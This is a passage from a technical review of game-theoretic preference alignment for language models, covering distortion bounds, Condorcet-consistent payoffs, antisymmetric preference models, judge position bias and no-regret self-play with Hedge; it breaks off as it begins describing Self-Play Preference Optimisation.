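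Pᵢ(y ≻ y′) = σ(β · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))).

The Bradley–Terry model holds for each person here, but it need not hold for the population. β measures how reliably people pick the response they like better. If someone choosing between a response with utility 1 and one with utility 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

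Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of users get utility 1 from response a and nothing from any other response. Everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from each of the others. At β = 4.6, the few users who strongly prefer a exactly offset the many who slightly prefer something else, so every pair splits 50–50. Response a has an average utility of 0.023, and every other response has 0.0098. Because the comparisons don't distinguish a from the other responses, a method can only find it by luck if there are many responses, and missing it lowers average utility by a factor of 2.34.

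In general, when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The maximal lottery achieves exactly this value. The proof follows from the definition of an unbeaten policy:

1. Let π be the equilibrium policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility. Nothing beats π, so P(π ≻ π*) − ½ ≥ 0.
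2. The function σ is curved, but it lies between straight lines over the relevant range. With U for average utility and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, this gives P(π ≻ π*) − ½ ≤ β · [U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π*)].
3. The right-hand side must therefore be at least zero, so U(π*)/U(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

The same proof works when both players must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference policy, because π* is then the best policy within that limit and still a permitted opponent. The results compare as follows:

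| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery (NLHF) | D(β), about β/2 | D(β), about β/2 |
| Borda (RLHF and DPO) | at least about β for large β, at most D(β)² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(β) | at least D(β) |

At β = 4.6, the guarantee for the maximal lottery is 2.34 and the upper bound for Borda is 5.5.

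The exponential loss arises when people mostly compare responses that the policy can hardly use. In Gölz and colleagues' example, almost every comparison involves a popular response c that the reference policy almost never gives. The KL limit effectively rules out c, so the policy must choose between a and b. Most people get a little utility from a and none from b, while a tiny minority gets a great deal from b. The scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how each does against c, and the minority's votes lift b slightly above a. RLHF then picks b, although a has a far higher average utility. If developers sample the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the loss has no upper bound.

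These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison data very different from the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Their guarantee for NLHF still holds with a KL penalty, but only against policies at least as close to the reference policy as the NLHF policy is. If the penalty is strong, all of those policies may be poor.

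### Other payoffs, and answers in proportion

The players in the game could receive some other function of the preference probability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which functions Ψ(P) preserve the properties above, assuming no exact ties. The equilibrium is Condorcet consistent exactly when Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for every t above one half and strictly less than Ψ(½) for every t below it. The function doesn't even have to increase steadily. Staying inside the Smith set requires more. If Ψ is continuous at ½, it must also satisfy

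Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½),

which means that the payoffs are antisymmetric once a constant has been subtracted. Some trained preference models give probabilities for the two orders of a pair that don't sum to one, and they can fail this test.

Many functions pass it, and they lead to different policies. For the worked example's cycle, with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, the equilibrium probabilities are:

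| Payoff | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only who won (Kreweras) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| P − ½ | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| ln[P/(1 − P)] | 25% | 64% | 12% |
| (P − ½)³ | 11% | 88% | 1% |

All four payoffs keep the policy inside the Smith set, but by Brandl and colleagues' theorem, only P − ½ has both the merging property and composition consistency. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logarithmic payoff equals the reward difference r(y) − r(y′), so the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

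No payoff of this kind makes a model answer in proportion to people's preferences, which Shi and colleagues call preference matching. Suppose 70% of people prefer y to y′, so preference matching requires answering y 70% of the time. With only two responses, y is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives it. The same happens with any Condorcet-consistent payoff. Shi and colleagues prove more broadly that no smooth and learnable function of the preference probabilities can guarantee a unique equilibrium equal to such a target policy, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In this example, RLHF can match preferences, since its closed-form solution with a uniform reference policy and τ = 1 gives y 70% of the time and y′ 30%.

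### Intensity, minorities and random answers

A majority of 51% who barely care can outvote 49% who care a great deal, because the preference matrix records how many people prefer a response but not how strongly. The best answer to this objection is that no method can infer intensity from a single choice, but the noise in people's choices reveals some of it, since people who care little choose less consistently. This is why the maximal lottery's distortion stays at 2.34 when β is 4.6. This answer fails if people reliably pick whichever response they like even slightly better. For that case, Gölz and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the distortion of every voting rule, random or not, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates. Developers who ask raters whether a response is "much better" and then keep only the winner discard direct evidence of intensity.

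The worry about minorities is harder to answer, because the equilibrium policy always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy never gives the other 49% the one they prefer. Liu and colleagues reply that a Condorcet winner will rarely exist when there are many possible responses, so the policy will mix. In their model each rater draws a ranking at random, with no ranking vastly more likely than another. The chance of a Condorcet winner then goes to zero as the number of responses n grows, roughly as 1/√n with three raters and nearly as 1/n with many.

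Real opinions have more structure than that. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". They also cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a pattern common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates and 59% with fifty. Even when a maximal lottery mixes, it uses few candidates, fewer than four on average in simulations with up to 30. Mixing therefore protects some minorities some of the time, and the probabilities depend on majority margins rather than group sizes.

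Defenders of majority rule can also point out that proportional answers satisfy fewer people on average. If 60% prefer one response and 40% the other, always giving the majority's choice satisfies 60% of people. Giving each response as often as people prefer it satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. But majority rule achieves the higher average by never giving the minority the response it prefers, so this argument won't persuade anyone whose concern is fairness. Gölz and colleagues themselves write that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient.

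*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes alignment in proportion to the population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF is optimal only if every user must get the same mixture of responses. Their groupwise method matches the best distortion bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. It had lower distortion than NLHF in every group in tests on people's coffee ratings and on ratings generated by language models. The number of comparisons it needs grows as the smallest group shrinks, in inverse proportion to that group's size.

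People may not want a lottery to decide what they are told. Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a president at random would be highly controversial, but point out that the maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. They also argue that chance is easier to accept when a group repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as where to have lunch, because the results even out. A language model that answers similar prompts from millions of people fits that description, and it already samples its responses. But the results even out across users, not for a patient who asks only one medical question.

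## Preference models and judges that supply the payoffs

All these results take the preference matrix as given. The matrix is too large to write down, so training needs a judge that can compare any two responses the policy produces. Developers either train a preference model on human comparisons or prompt a general-purpose language model to pick the better response. The policy then approaches the equilibrium of the judge's matrix, so the judge's errors become errors in the payoffs.

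### Training a model to compare two responses

A pairwise preference model reads a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and outputs its estimate of P(y ≻ y′). Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model that can already answer a question such as "which do you prefer, 1 or 2?" and training it further on human choices. The loss for each comparison is the cross-entropy, −ln P(winner ≻ loser). Suppose 70% of people prefer y to y′ and the model's estimate is p. Over many votes, the average loss is

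−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. The lowest value is at p = 0.7, so the model does best by reporting the true share.

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which policy produced the training data. The loss weights each pair of responses by how often it appears. An ideal preference model can fit each pair separately, so changing the weights doesn't change the best estimate for any pair that appears in the data. A reward model must use the same score for a response in every comparison, so if the comparisons conflict, the best compromise depends on the weights.

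In the earlier cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, response 3 gets the highest Bradley–Terry score when all three pairs are equally common. If the data instead come from a policy that produces response 1 in 10% of samples and responses 2 and 3 in 45% each, comparisons of 2 with 3 are 4.5 times as common as those of either other pair. The best-fitting scores become 0 for response 1, 0.90 for response 2 and 0.36 for response 3, so response 2 now ranks first although nobody's preferences have changed. An ideal preference model outputs 60%, 70% and 90% in both cases. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers who keep collecting data from an improving policy must relearn a reward model each round but can keep a preference model and add to it.

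With finite data, some of the dependence returns. If a policy gives response 1 once in a thousand samples and the other two equally often, 10,000 random pairs include only about ten comparisons of response 1 with response 3. An estimate of 90% from ten votes has a standard error of more than nine percentage points. A neural network can also learn from similar texts, but its accuracy on a pair still depends on how much data it has near that pair. The argument gives no guarantee for responses that never appear in the data, and a policy can drift towards them during training. Munos and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty.

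### Models with antisymmetry built in

Many preference models take the two responses as a single text, one after the other. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order of the responses then affects which one the model prefers. Because a language model processes text from left to right, it can use the first response when processing the second, but not the other way round. Shuffling the order during training helps, but the output remains "highly asymmetric". This format also takes on the order of K² runs of the model to compare K responses with one another, while a reward model needs only K.

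Zhang and colleagues instead give each response a list of numbers, its embedding v(y), and calculate the preference from two embeddings. With two coordinates per response, the formula is

s(y, y′) = λ · [v₂(y) · v₁(y′) − v₁(y) · v₂(y′)] and P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y, y′)),

where λ sets the strength of the preferences for the prompt. Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of s, and σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), so the two probabilities always sum to one. The model has to read each response only once, and the remaining arithmetic is cheap.

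If every embedding has length one, each response is a point on a circle at some angle θ, and the score is λ · sin(θ(y) − θ(y′)). A response beats any other that is less than half a turn behind it. Rock-paper-scissors fits if the three moves are evenly spaced:

| | Angle | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Paper | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Scissors | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

In rock-paper-scissors, each move is 120° ahead of the move it beats, so the winner's score is λ · sin 120°, or 0.87λ. Setting λ to 0.8 gives the two-to-one majorities of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and setting it to 5.3 means each winner is preferred 99% of the time.

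The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If response y has the embedding (1, r(y)) and λ = 1, the score is r(y) − r(y′). These points all lie on the same side of the origin, so they can't surround it and no cycle can form.

For more complex preferences, the model adds up several such pairs of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates are enough to reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores for k responses. They also built artificial preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several criteria. The embedding model got 100% of these comparisons right, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got between 50% and 63%. The reward model could have scored at most 67%, because no ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right.

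Two coordinates can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, because it would have to be less than half a turn ahead of all of them, and the members of a cycle never fit within half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that four coordinates can represent some such cases, but no fixed number can represent them all. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward difference, r(y) − r(y′), to the embedding score. The cyclic part is bounded, so a response with a large enough lead in reward always wins.

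For three responses, this split into rewards and a cycle is exact. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, the log-odds ln[P/(1 − P)] are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. Rewards of −0.60, 0.15 and 0.45 for responses 1, 2 and 3, plus a pure cycle in which each response leads the next by 1.15, reproduce all three. For instance, response 3 leads response 1 by 0.45 + 0.60 + 1.15 = 2.20.

The benefit on standard tests is small. On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses, Huang and colleagues report 70.10% for Bradley–Terry, 70.08% for two-coordinate embeddings and 70.95% for the hybrid, all with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the hybrid led Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points. But accuracy at picking the best response reveals little about cycles. The size of the hybrid's cyclic part isn't a reliable measure of them either, because the trained embeddings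 did not average to zero as the theory requires and may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking.

Antisymmetry also makes it possible to learn the equilibrium from fewer comparisons. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that

P(y ≻ y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)).

Here φ(y) is a known list of d features of response y, and μ is a function such as σ. The unknown Θ is an antisymmetric table of low rank, which means that a few underlying patterns generate all its entries. The learner estimates Θ from comparisons and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game, with a penalty that keeps policies from becoming too extreme. Lee and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against its worst opponent is at most a constant times the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.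 The proof has three main steps:

1. Every antisymmetric game has a value of one half, including the estimated one. The learned policy π therefore gets at least one half against every opponent in the estimated game, and any shortfall in the true game comes from the error in Θ.
2. That error is antisymmetric too, so it cancels when π plays against itself. It matters only to the extent that the worst opponent differs from π.
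3. The penalty makes it costly for the opponent to differ, which limits the difference to a multiple of the square root of the shortfall. With an estimation error of ε, this gives shortfall ≤ c · ε · √shortfall, plus a term of order ε², so the shortfall itself is of order ε².

Earlier proofs relied on the closed-form solution for a KL penalty, but this one works for any strongly convex penalty. The resulting bound on the total shortfall over T rounds grows only like (log T)², but it also grows like d⁴, which is enormous for embeddings with thousands of coordinates. A second algorithm has a bound that depends on the rank of Θ instead of d, but it grows like √T. Both results assume that the features are known and that the available responses vary enough in them.

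### Position bias in prompted judges

Developers can ask a capable language model which response is better instead of training a preference model. These judges often favour a response because of its position, whether first or second. Suppose a judge picks y 75% of the time when y comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second, so it picks y′ 55% of the time when y′ comes first. If developers always put the row player's response first, the entries for the pair are 0.75 and 0.55, which sum to 1.3 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives payoffs of +0.25 and +0.05, which are both positive, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The same bias can give a response a positive payoff against an exact copy of itself.

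Averaging over both orders restores antisymmetry. If q(y, y′) is the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first, the average is

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ · [q(y, y′) + 1 − q(y′, y)].

| | y comes first | y′ comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks y | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Judge picks y′ | 25% | 55% | 40% |

Swapping y and y′ in the formula turns P into 1 − P, so the two entries sum to one for any judge, however biased.

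Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, so comparing every pair of five responses takes 20 calls instead of 10. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also call the judge twice in each order to reduce randomness, which makes four calls per pair. Choosing one order at random takes fewer calls and gives the right answer on average, but each call still contains the full bias, so a call in the example yields either 75% or 45%. Xu and colleagues found that, for stronger judges, using both orders reduced position bias more than random assignment did, with reductions of 17% to 44%.

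Antisymmetric payoffs can still be wrong. Suppose position bias adds 2 to the log-odds of the response that comes first, so the judge would pick the first of two identical responses 88% of the time. A true preference of 90% then appears as 98.5% in one order and 55% in the other, which average to 77%. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, each majority still favors the same response, but the margins shrink by different proportions, so the equilibrium probabilities change from 29%, 57% and 14% to 23%, 66% and 11%.

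### Confident verdicts on near-identical responses

A judge can also be overconfident. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM, a small preference model used as the judge in the self-play method SPPO, often gave one response a large margin over another with almost the same meaning. Such pairs arise in self-play because both responses come from the same policy. Training then pushes the policy to distinguish between them for no good reason.

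S-SPPO moves each preference towards one half according to the similarity S of the two responses, which a separate model rates from 0 to 1:

P_c(y ≻ y′) = ½ + (1 − S) · (P(y ≻ y′) − ½).

At S = 0.9, a preference of 95% becomes 54.5% and the reverse preference of 5% becomes 45.5%, so the two still sum to one. The formula multiplies the payoffs A by 1 − S. Since S is the same in both directions, the game remains antisymmetric and constant-sum.

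However, the calibrated game can have a different equilibrium. If responses 1 and 3 in the cycle above have a similarity of 0.5 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, calibration halves the margin between them. The equilibrium then changes from 29%, 57% and 14% to 40%, 40% and 20%.

The proof by Chen and colleagues applies to the formula for individual pairs. Their training procedure simplifies this by selecting the best and worst of five responses and scaling both average win rates by the similarity between those two, so the guarantee doesn't strictly carry over. In a test with Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the calibration alone raised the length-adjusted win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%. If the similarity model rates two responses as similar despite a crucial difference, such as a minus sign, the calibration weakens a valid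 signal but doesn't reverse it.

### How often preferences cycle

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, at least three raters each rank n responses, and a majority decides each pair. The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

The reason is easiest to see with three raters who rank responses at random. Any given three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 300 responses can be divided into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

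The theorem also covers raters who tend to favour some responses. Each response i has a weight wᵢ within fixed bounds, and a rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. A random rater then places response i above response j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), which is a Bradley–Terry probability, so an entire population of such raters has no majority cycles. Cycles arise only because a small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance. The theorem therefore shows that a few raters' votes on many responses will contain cycles, but it gives no reason to expect cycles in the population those raters represent.

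Evidence on how often human preferences form cycles is limited. The review of 37 studies mentioned earlier suggests that cycles are uncommon, although Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found some in real data. They also calculate that about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. Their calculation treats every division as equally likely, so it doesn't estimate how often cycles occur in practice. Many preference datasets can't provide that estimate because detecting a majority cycle requires enough people to judge all three pairs among the same three responses, and a dataset with two responses per prompt has no such triples.

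Language-model judges are easier to test. Xu and colleagues took three models' answers to each instruction in the AlpacaEval dataset and had a judge compare every pair in both orders. The table shows how often the judge's preferences were inconsistent with any ranking:

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| One well ahead of two similar ones | 5.96% | 22.48% |
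| Two similar ones well ahead of the third | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the answers apart and mostly followed its biases. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models were similar in quality, which is the case closest to self-play. When Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models. Both judges date from 2023, and current models may well be more consistent. Better judge prompts seem to help little. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier trials of six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

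A cycle in a judge's verdicts is a poor reason for a policy to randomise. If people agree on a ranking but the judge's verdicts form a cycle, the equilibrium mixture reflects the judge's errors rather than disagreement among people.

### What the game offers if cycles are rare

Without cycles or ties there is always a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives that response and the game loses its most distinctive feature, an equilibrium that mixes several responses. This policy can still differ from the one that maximises reward, as it did for the five raters in the earlier example. The distortion guarantee also holds without cycles, and the equilibrium doesn't depend on which policy generated the comparisons, whereas fitted reward scores can.

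Munos and colleagues note that the two objectives can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a model can learn only one of two policies. The steady policy always gives a response with a score of 1, while the risky policy gives a response with a score of 10 in 20% of cases and a score of 0 in the rest. The risky policy has the higher average score, 2, so maximising reward leads to it. But the judge prefers its response to the steady policy's only 42% of the time (0.2 · σ(9) + 0.8 · σ(−1) = 0.42), so the steady policy wins the game. If the model could learn to give the response with a score of 10 every time, both methods would lead to that policy. In such cases, a reward model gives the same result with K evaluations instead of about K².

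## Why one learner playing against itself is enough

Because the full preference matrix is too large to solve directly, training has to approach the equilibrium by generating outputs, comparing them and shifting probability towards the winners. Earlier methods did this with two competing learners, but antisymmetry makes the second one unnecessary.

### Two learners sparring

In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees only that machine's payout. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, the learner instead picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. The main example is a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods and records which method's results people click.

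Their algorithm keeps one candidate and compares it with all remaining challengers in turn. It drops any challenger that is clearly worse and replaces the candidate with any challenger that is clearly better. It assumes that the options have a consistent ranking. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, a search that starts from response 1 would most likely replace it with response 3, then replace response 3 with response 2, and stop there, although 60% of people prefer response 1 to response 2.

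Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, proposed Sparring, which uses one ordinary bandit algorithm to pick the left option and another to pick the right. After each duel, the algorithm that picked the winner receives 1 and the other receives 0. Sparring beat the alternatives in all 16 of their test settings, each with six options and a consistent ranking. But they couldn't prove that it works when the options' values are fixed, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing, and they worried that the two might get stuck together in a poor state.

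Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped the assumption of a ranking. They treated the preference matrix as a zero-sum game and aimed for its equilibrium, which they named the von Neumann winner. Their first method runs two copies of a bandit algorithm called Exp4.P against each other. Exp4.P's guarantee allows payoffs to change in any way from round to round, so it still holds against an opponent that changes its strategy. They proved that the average policy approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. The method's time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of policies, but two further algorithms avoid this by calling a standard classification method as a subroutine.

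Swamy and colleagues also point out that training two neural networks against each other is notoriously unstable, and that both have to fit in memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting what the optimiser stores.

### Regret and the average policy

The guarantee for two learners depends on regret, which is the best fixed choice's total score minus the learner's. Suppose that over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, an opponent plays rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times. Always playing paper would have won 50 rounds and lost 20, for a score of 30, which is higher than always playing rock or always playing scissors. A learner that scored 18 therefore has a regret of 12.

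In the preference game, let π_t be the learner's policy in round t and π′_t the opponent's. The learner's regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = max over y of Σ A(y, π′_t) − Σ A(π_t, π′_t), summing over rounds 1 to T.

A no-regret algorithm ensures that Reg(T)/T goes to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does. Total regret can still grow, but only more slowly than the number of rounds.

Now let both players use no-regret algorithms, and let π̄ and π̄′ be the averages of their policies over all T rounds. Adding the two regrets cancels what the players actually earned, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Only the hindsight terms remain. Since payoffs are averages, the total payoff of a response y against all the opponent's policies is T times its payoff against their average. Dividing by T therefore gives

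max over y of A(y, π̄′) + max over y of A(y, π̄) = [Reg₁(T) + Reg₂(T)] / T.

The left side adds up the most that any response can gain against each average policy. Neither term can be negative, because every policy ties with itself. So if the right side goes to zero, both average policies approach an equilibrium.

*Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) states this theorem for zero-sum games in general and credits it to a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Their earlier paper, *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), gives a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem using a similar argument, in which a single no-regret learner faces an opponent that always gives the best reply.

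The average policy gives each response its average probability over the T rounds. To sample from it, one picks a round at random and samples a whole response from that round's policy. Averaging the networks' weights would generally produce a different policy.

### Deleting the second learner

Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner is enough by starting with two copies of the same no-regret algorithm and showing that they never diverge:

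1. Both copies start with the same policy, so π₁ = π′₁.
2. Suppose that they still have the same policy in round t. The first copy's payoff for a response y is A(y, π′_t). The second copy's payoff for y is −A(π_t, y), which antisymmetry turns into A(y, π_t). The two policies are equal, so the two payoffs are equal too, for every response.
3. Both copies now have the same policy and the same feedback, and they follow the same rule, so they choose the same policy for round t + 1. If the rule uses random numbers, the copies can share them.
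4. By induction, the copies agree in every round. We can delete one of them and let the other play against its own current policy.

The guarantee for two learners also holds for one learner playing against itself. Both regrets equal Reg(T), so the average policy π̄ is a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate equilibrium. The factor of two appears because the approximation error adds up what each player could gain by changing policy.

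For a single policy, the result is even simpler. A policy always ties with itself, so A(π_t, π_t) = 0 and the learner's own earnings drop out of the regret:

Reg(T) = max over y of Σ A(y, π_t) = T · max over y of A(y, π̄).

The exploitability of the average policy is exactly Reg(T)/T, the learner's average regret per round. If the regret after 1,000 rounds is 20, the average policy wins at least 48% of comparisons against any opponent, and at least one opponent limits it to exactly 48%.

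The second step fails without antisymmetry. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads 60% of the time. Heads earns the player who wants a match 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and the other player −0.2, so two identical learners would move in opposite directions after one round. A judge with position bias causes the same problem unless developers average its verdicts over both orders.

An earlier single-learner method, *SelfSparring* from *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017), draws all the competing options from one bandit algorithm. But Swamy and colleagues note that its guarantee depends on strong linearity assumptions. Their own proof works with any no-regret algorithm and any antisymmetric preference function.

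### The Hedge update

Hedge is the best-known no-regret algorithm for games like this. After each round, it multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of η times the response's payoff against the current policy:

π_new(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · A(y, π_t)) / Z_t.

The number Z_t rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

The rule follows from the closed-form solution for RLHF. Let the reward be A(y, π_t), the reference policy be the current policy and τ be 1/η. The objective is then to maximise

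A(π, π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t),

and the solution is proportional to π_t(y) · exp(η · A(y, π_t)), as in the Hedge update. Each round is thus a small RLHF problem in which the reward measures how well a response does against the current policy. The reward changes whenever the policy does. A small η makes the KL penalty strong and the step short.

In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, starting from a uniform policy with η = 1, the first rounds are:

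| Round | Policy (1, 2, 3) | Payoffs against the policy (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.100, +0.033, +0.067 |
| 2 | 0.301, 0.344, 0.355 | −0.108, +0.041, +0.052 |
| 3 | 0.269, 0.357, 0.373 | −0.114, +0.048, +0.036 |
| 4 | 0.240, 0.374, 0.386 | −0.117, +0.053, +0.021 |
| 5 | 0.213, 0.393, 0.394 | −0.118, +0.057, +0.006 |
| 6 | 0.189, 0.416, 0.395 | −0.117, +0.060, −0.008 |

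For example, response 1 has a payoff of (0 + 0.1 − 0.4)/3 = −0.1 in the first round, so its probability is multiplied by exp(−0.1) = 0.905 before rescaling. Response 3's probability grows most at first because it beats response 1 heavily. As response 1 becomes rarer, response 3's average payoff against the current policy falls. By round 6 that payoff is negative, and response 3's probability starts to decline.

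The first five rounds also illustrate the link between regret and exploitability. Response 2 has the highest total payoff, so the regret is 0.233. The average of the five policies is about (0.271, 0.360, 0.368). Response 2 beats this average 54.7% of the time, a margin of 0.047, which is 0.233 divided by five. The uniform policy is easier to exploit, since response 3 beats it 56.7% of the time.

A short proof bounds the regret of Hedge in self-play:

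1. After T rounds, the probability of y is π₁(y) · exp(η · Σ A(y, π_t)), divided by the product of all the Z_t. A probability can't exceed one, so η · Σ A(y, π_t) ≤ ln(1/π₁(y)) + Σ ln Z_t.
2. The payoffs against π_t average zero under π_t and lie between −½ and ½. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives ln Z_t ≤ η²/8.
3. With n responses and a uniform start, it follows that Reg(T) ≤ ln(n)/η + η · T/8. The best step size is η = √(8 · ln(n)/T), which gives Reg(T) ≤ √(T · ln(n)/2).

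The exploitability of the average policy is therefore at most √(ln(n)/(2T)). With three responses, about 5,500 rounds are enough to guarantee a preference rate of at least 49% against every opponent. With 10⁴⁷⁰ responses, the same guarantee takes only about 5.4 million rounds, because the required number grows with ln(n) rather than n, though each round uses the exact win rate of every response. A good starting model also helps, because the first step of the proof shows that the guarantee against a particular response y depends on ln(1/π₁(y)), which is much smaller than ln(n) if the model already gives y a reasonable probability.

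Since the deletion argument doesn't depend on the algorithm, a single learner can use a faster one. Optimistic Hedge counts the most recent payoff twice, using the second count as a forecast of the next payoff. This works well against an opponent that changes slowly, such as another copy of the same algorithm. Tsuchiya reports that the combined regret of two such players stays below a constant however long they play. Converted to the payoffs used here, the bound on exploitability is (ln(n) + ¼)/T. With three responses, Optimistic Hedge therefore needs 135 rounds to guarantee the same exploitability that ordinary Hedge guarantees after 5,500. These guarantees all apply to the average policy, because the latest policy may circle the equilibrium or even move away from it.

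### Faster convergence when one policy is clearly best

Ordinary Hedge can converge faster when the preferences contain no cycle. Swamy and colleagues show this for the case where one policy beats every other by a margin of at least Δ and no other pair has a margin above Δ. The error of the average policy then shrinks like n/(Δ · T), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of policies. Without these conditions, the error bound shrinks only like 1/√T.

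Under these conditions, the best policy has the highest payoff in every round, whatever the current mixture is. Its lead in total payoff over the other policies grows each round, so their probabilities shrink exponentially and regret nearly stops accumulating.

The conditions are stricter than having a Condorcet winner. In the earlier table where response 4 narrowly beats each response in a three-way cycle, its smallest margin is 0.01, but the margins inside the cycle reach 0.04. Even Bradley–Terry preferences can fail the conditions. With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, the top response beats the second only 52.5% of the time, while the second beats the third 87% of the time. The reasoning still applies here because a higher score means a higher payoff against any opponent, but the speed depends on how far apart those payoffs are. The bound also includes a factor of n, which makes it useless for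 language models.

### Learning from one comparison at a time

So far, the learner has seen the payoff of every response in every round, but a real judge may provide only one comparison per round. In that case, the learner can sample two responses from its current policy π_t and score the winner +½ and the loser −½. Each sampled response y gives an estimate of all the payoffs, with y's score divided by π_t(y) as the estimate for y and zero for every other response. Dividing by π_t(y) offsets the probability of sampling y, so the estimate is correct on average. The single learner can use either response's estimate or a weighted average of the two.

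Dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates noisy. A win counts as 1.67 for a response with probability 0.3, but as 500 for one with probability 0.001. To limit the noise, Swamy and colleagues mix in a small share of uniformly random choices. They prove that the error of the average policy still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

A robot also has to choose many actions in a row. The judge compares trajectories, which are complete records of what the robot did and what happened. In theory, a separate copy of Hedge can run at every possible history of the task. For a task with H steps and k actions at each step, this gives an exploitability of at most 2H · √(ln(k)/T) in the units used here. The bound is too loose to predict practical training times. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would take more than four billion rounds to guarantee a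 preference rate of 49%.

### Self-Play Preference Optimisation in practice

The practical version of the method is Self-Play Preference Optimisation (SPO). It leaves the policy update to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and changes only the reward. The algorithm repeats five steps:

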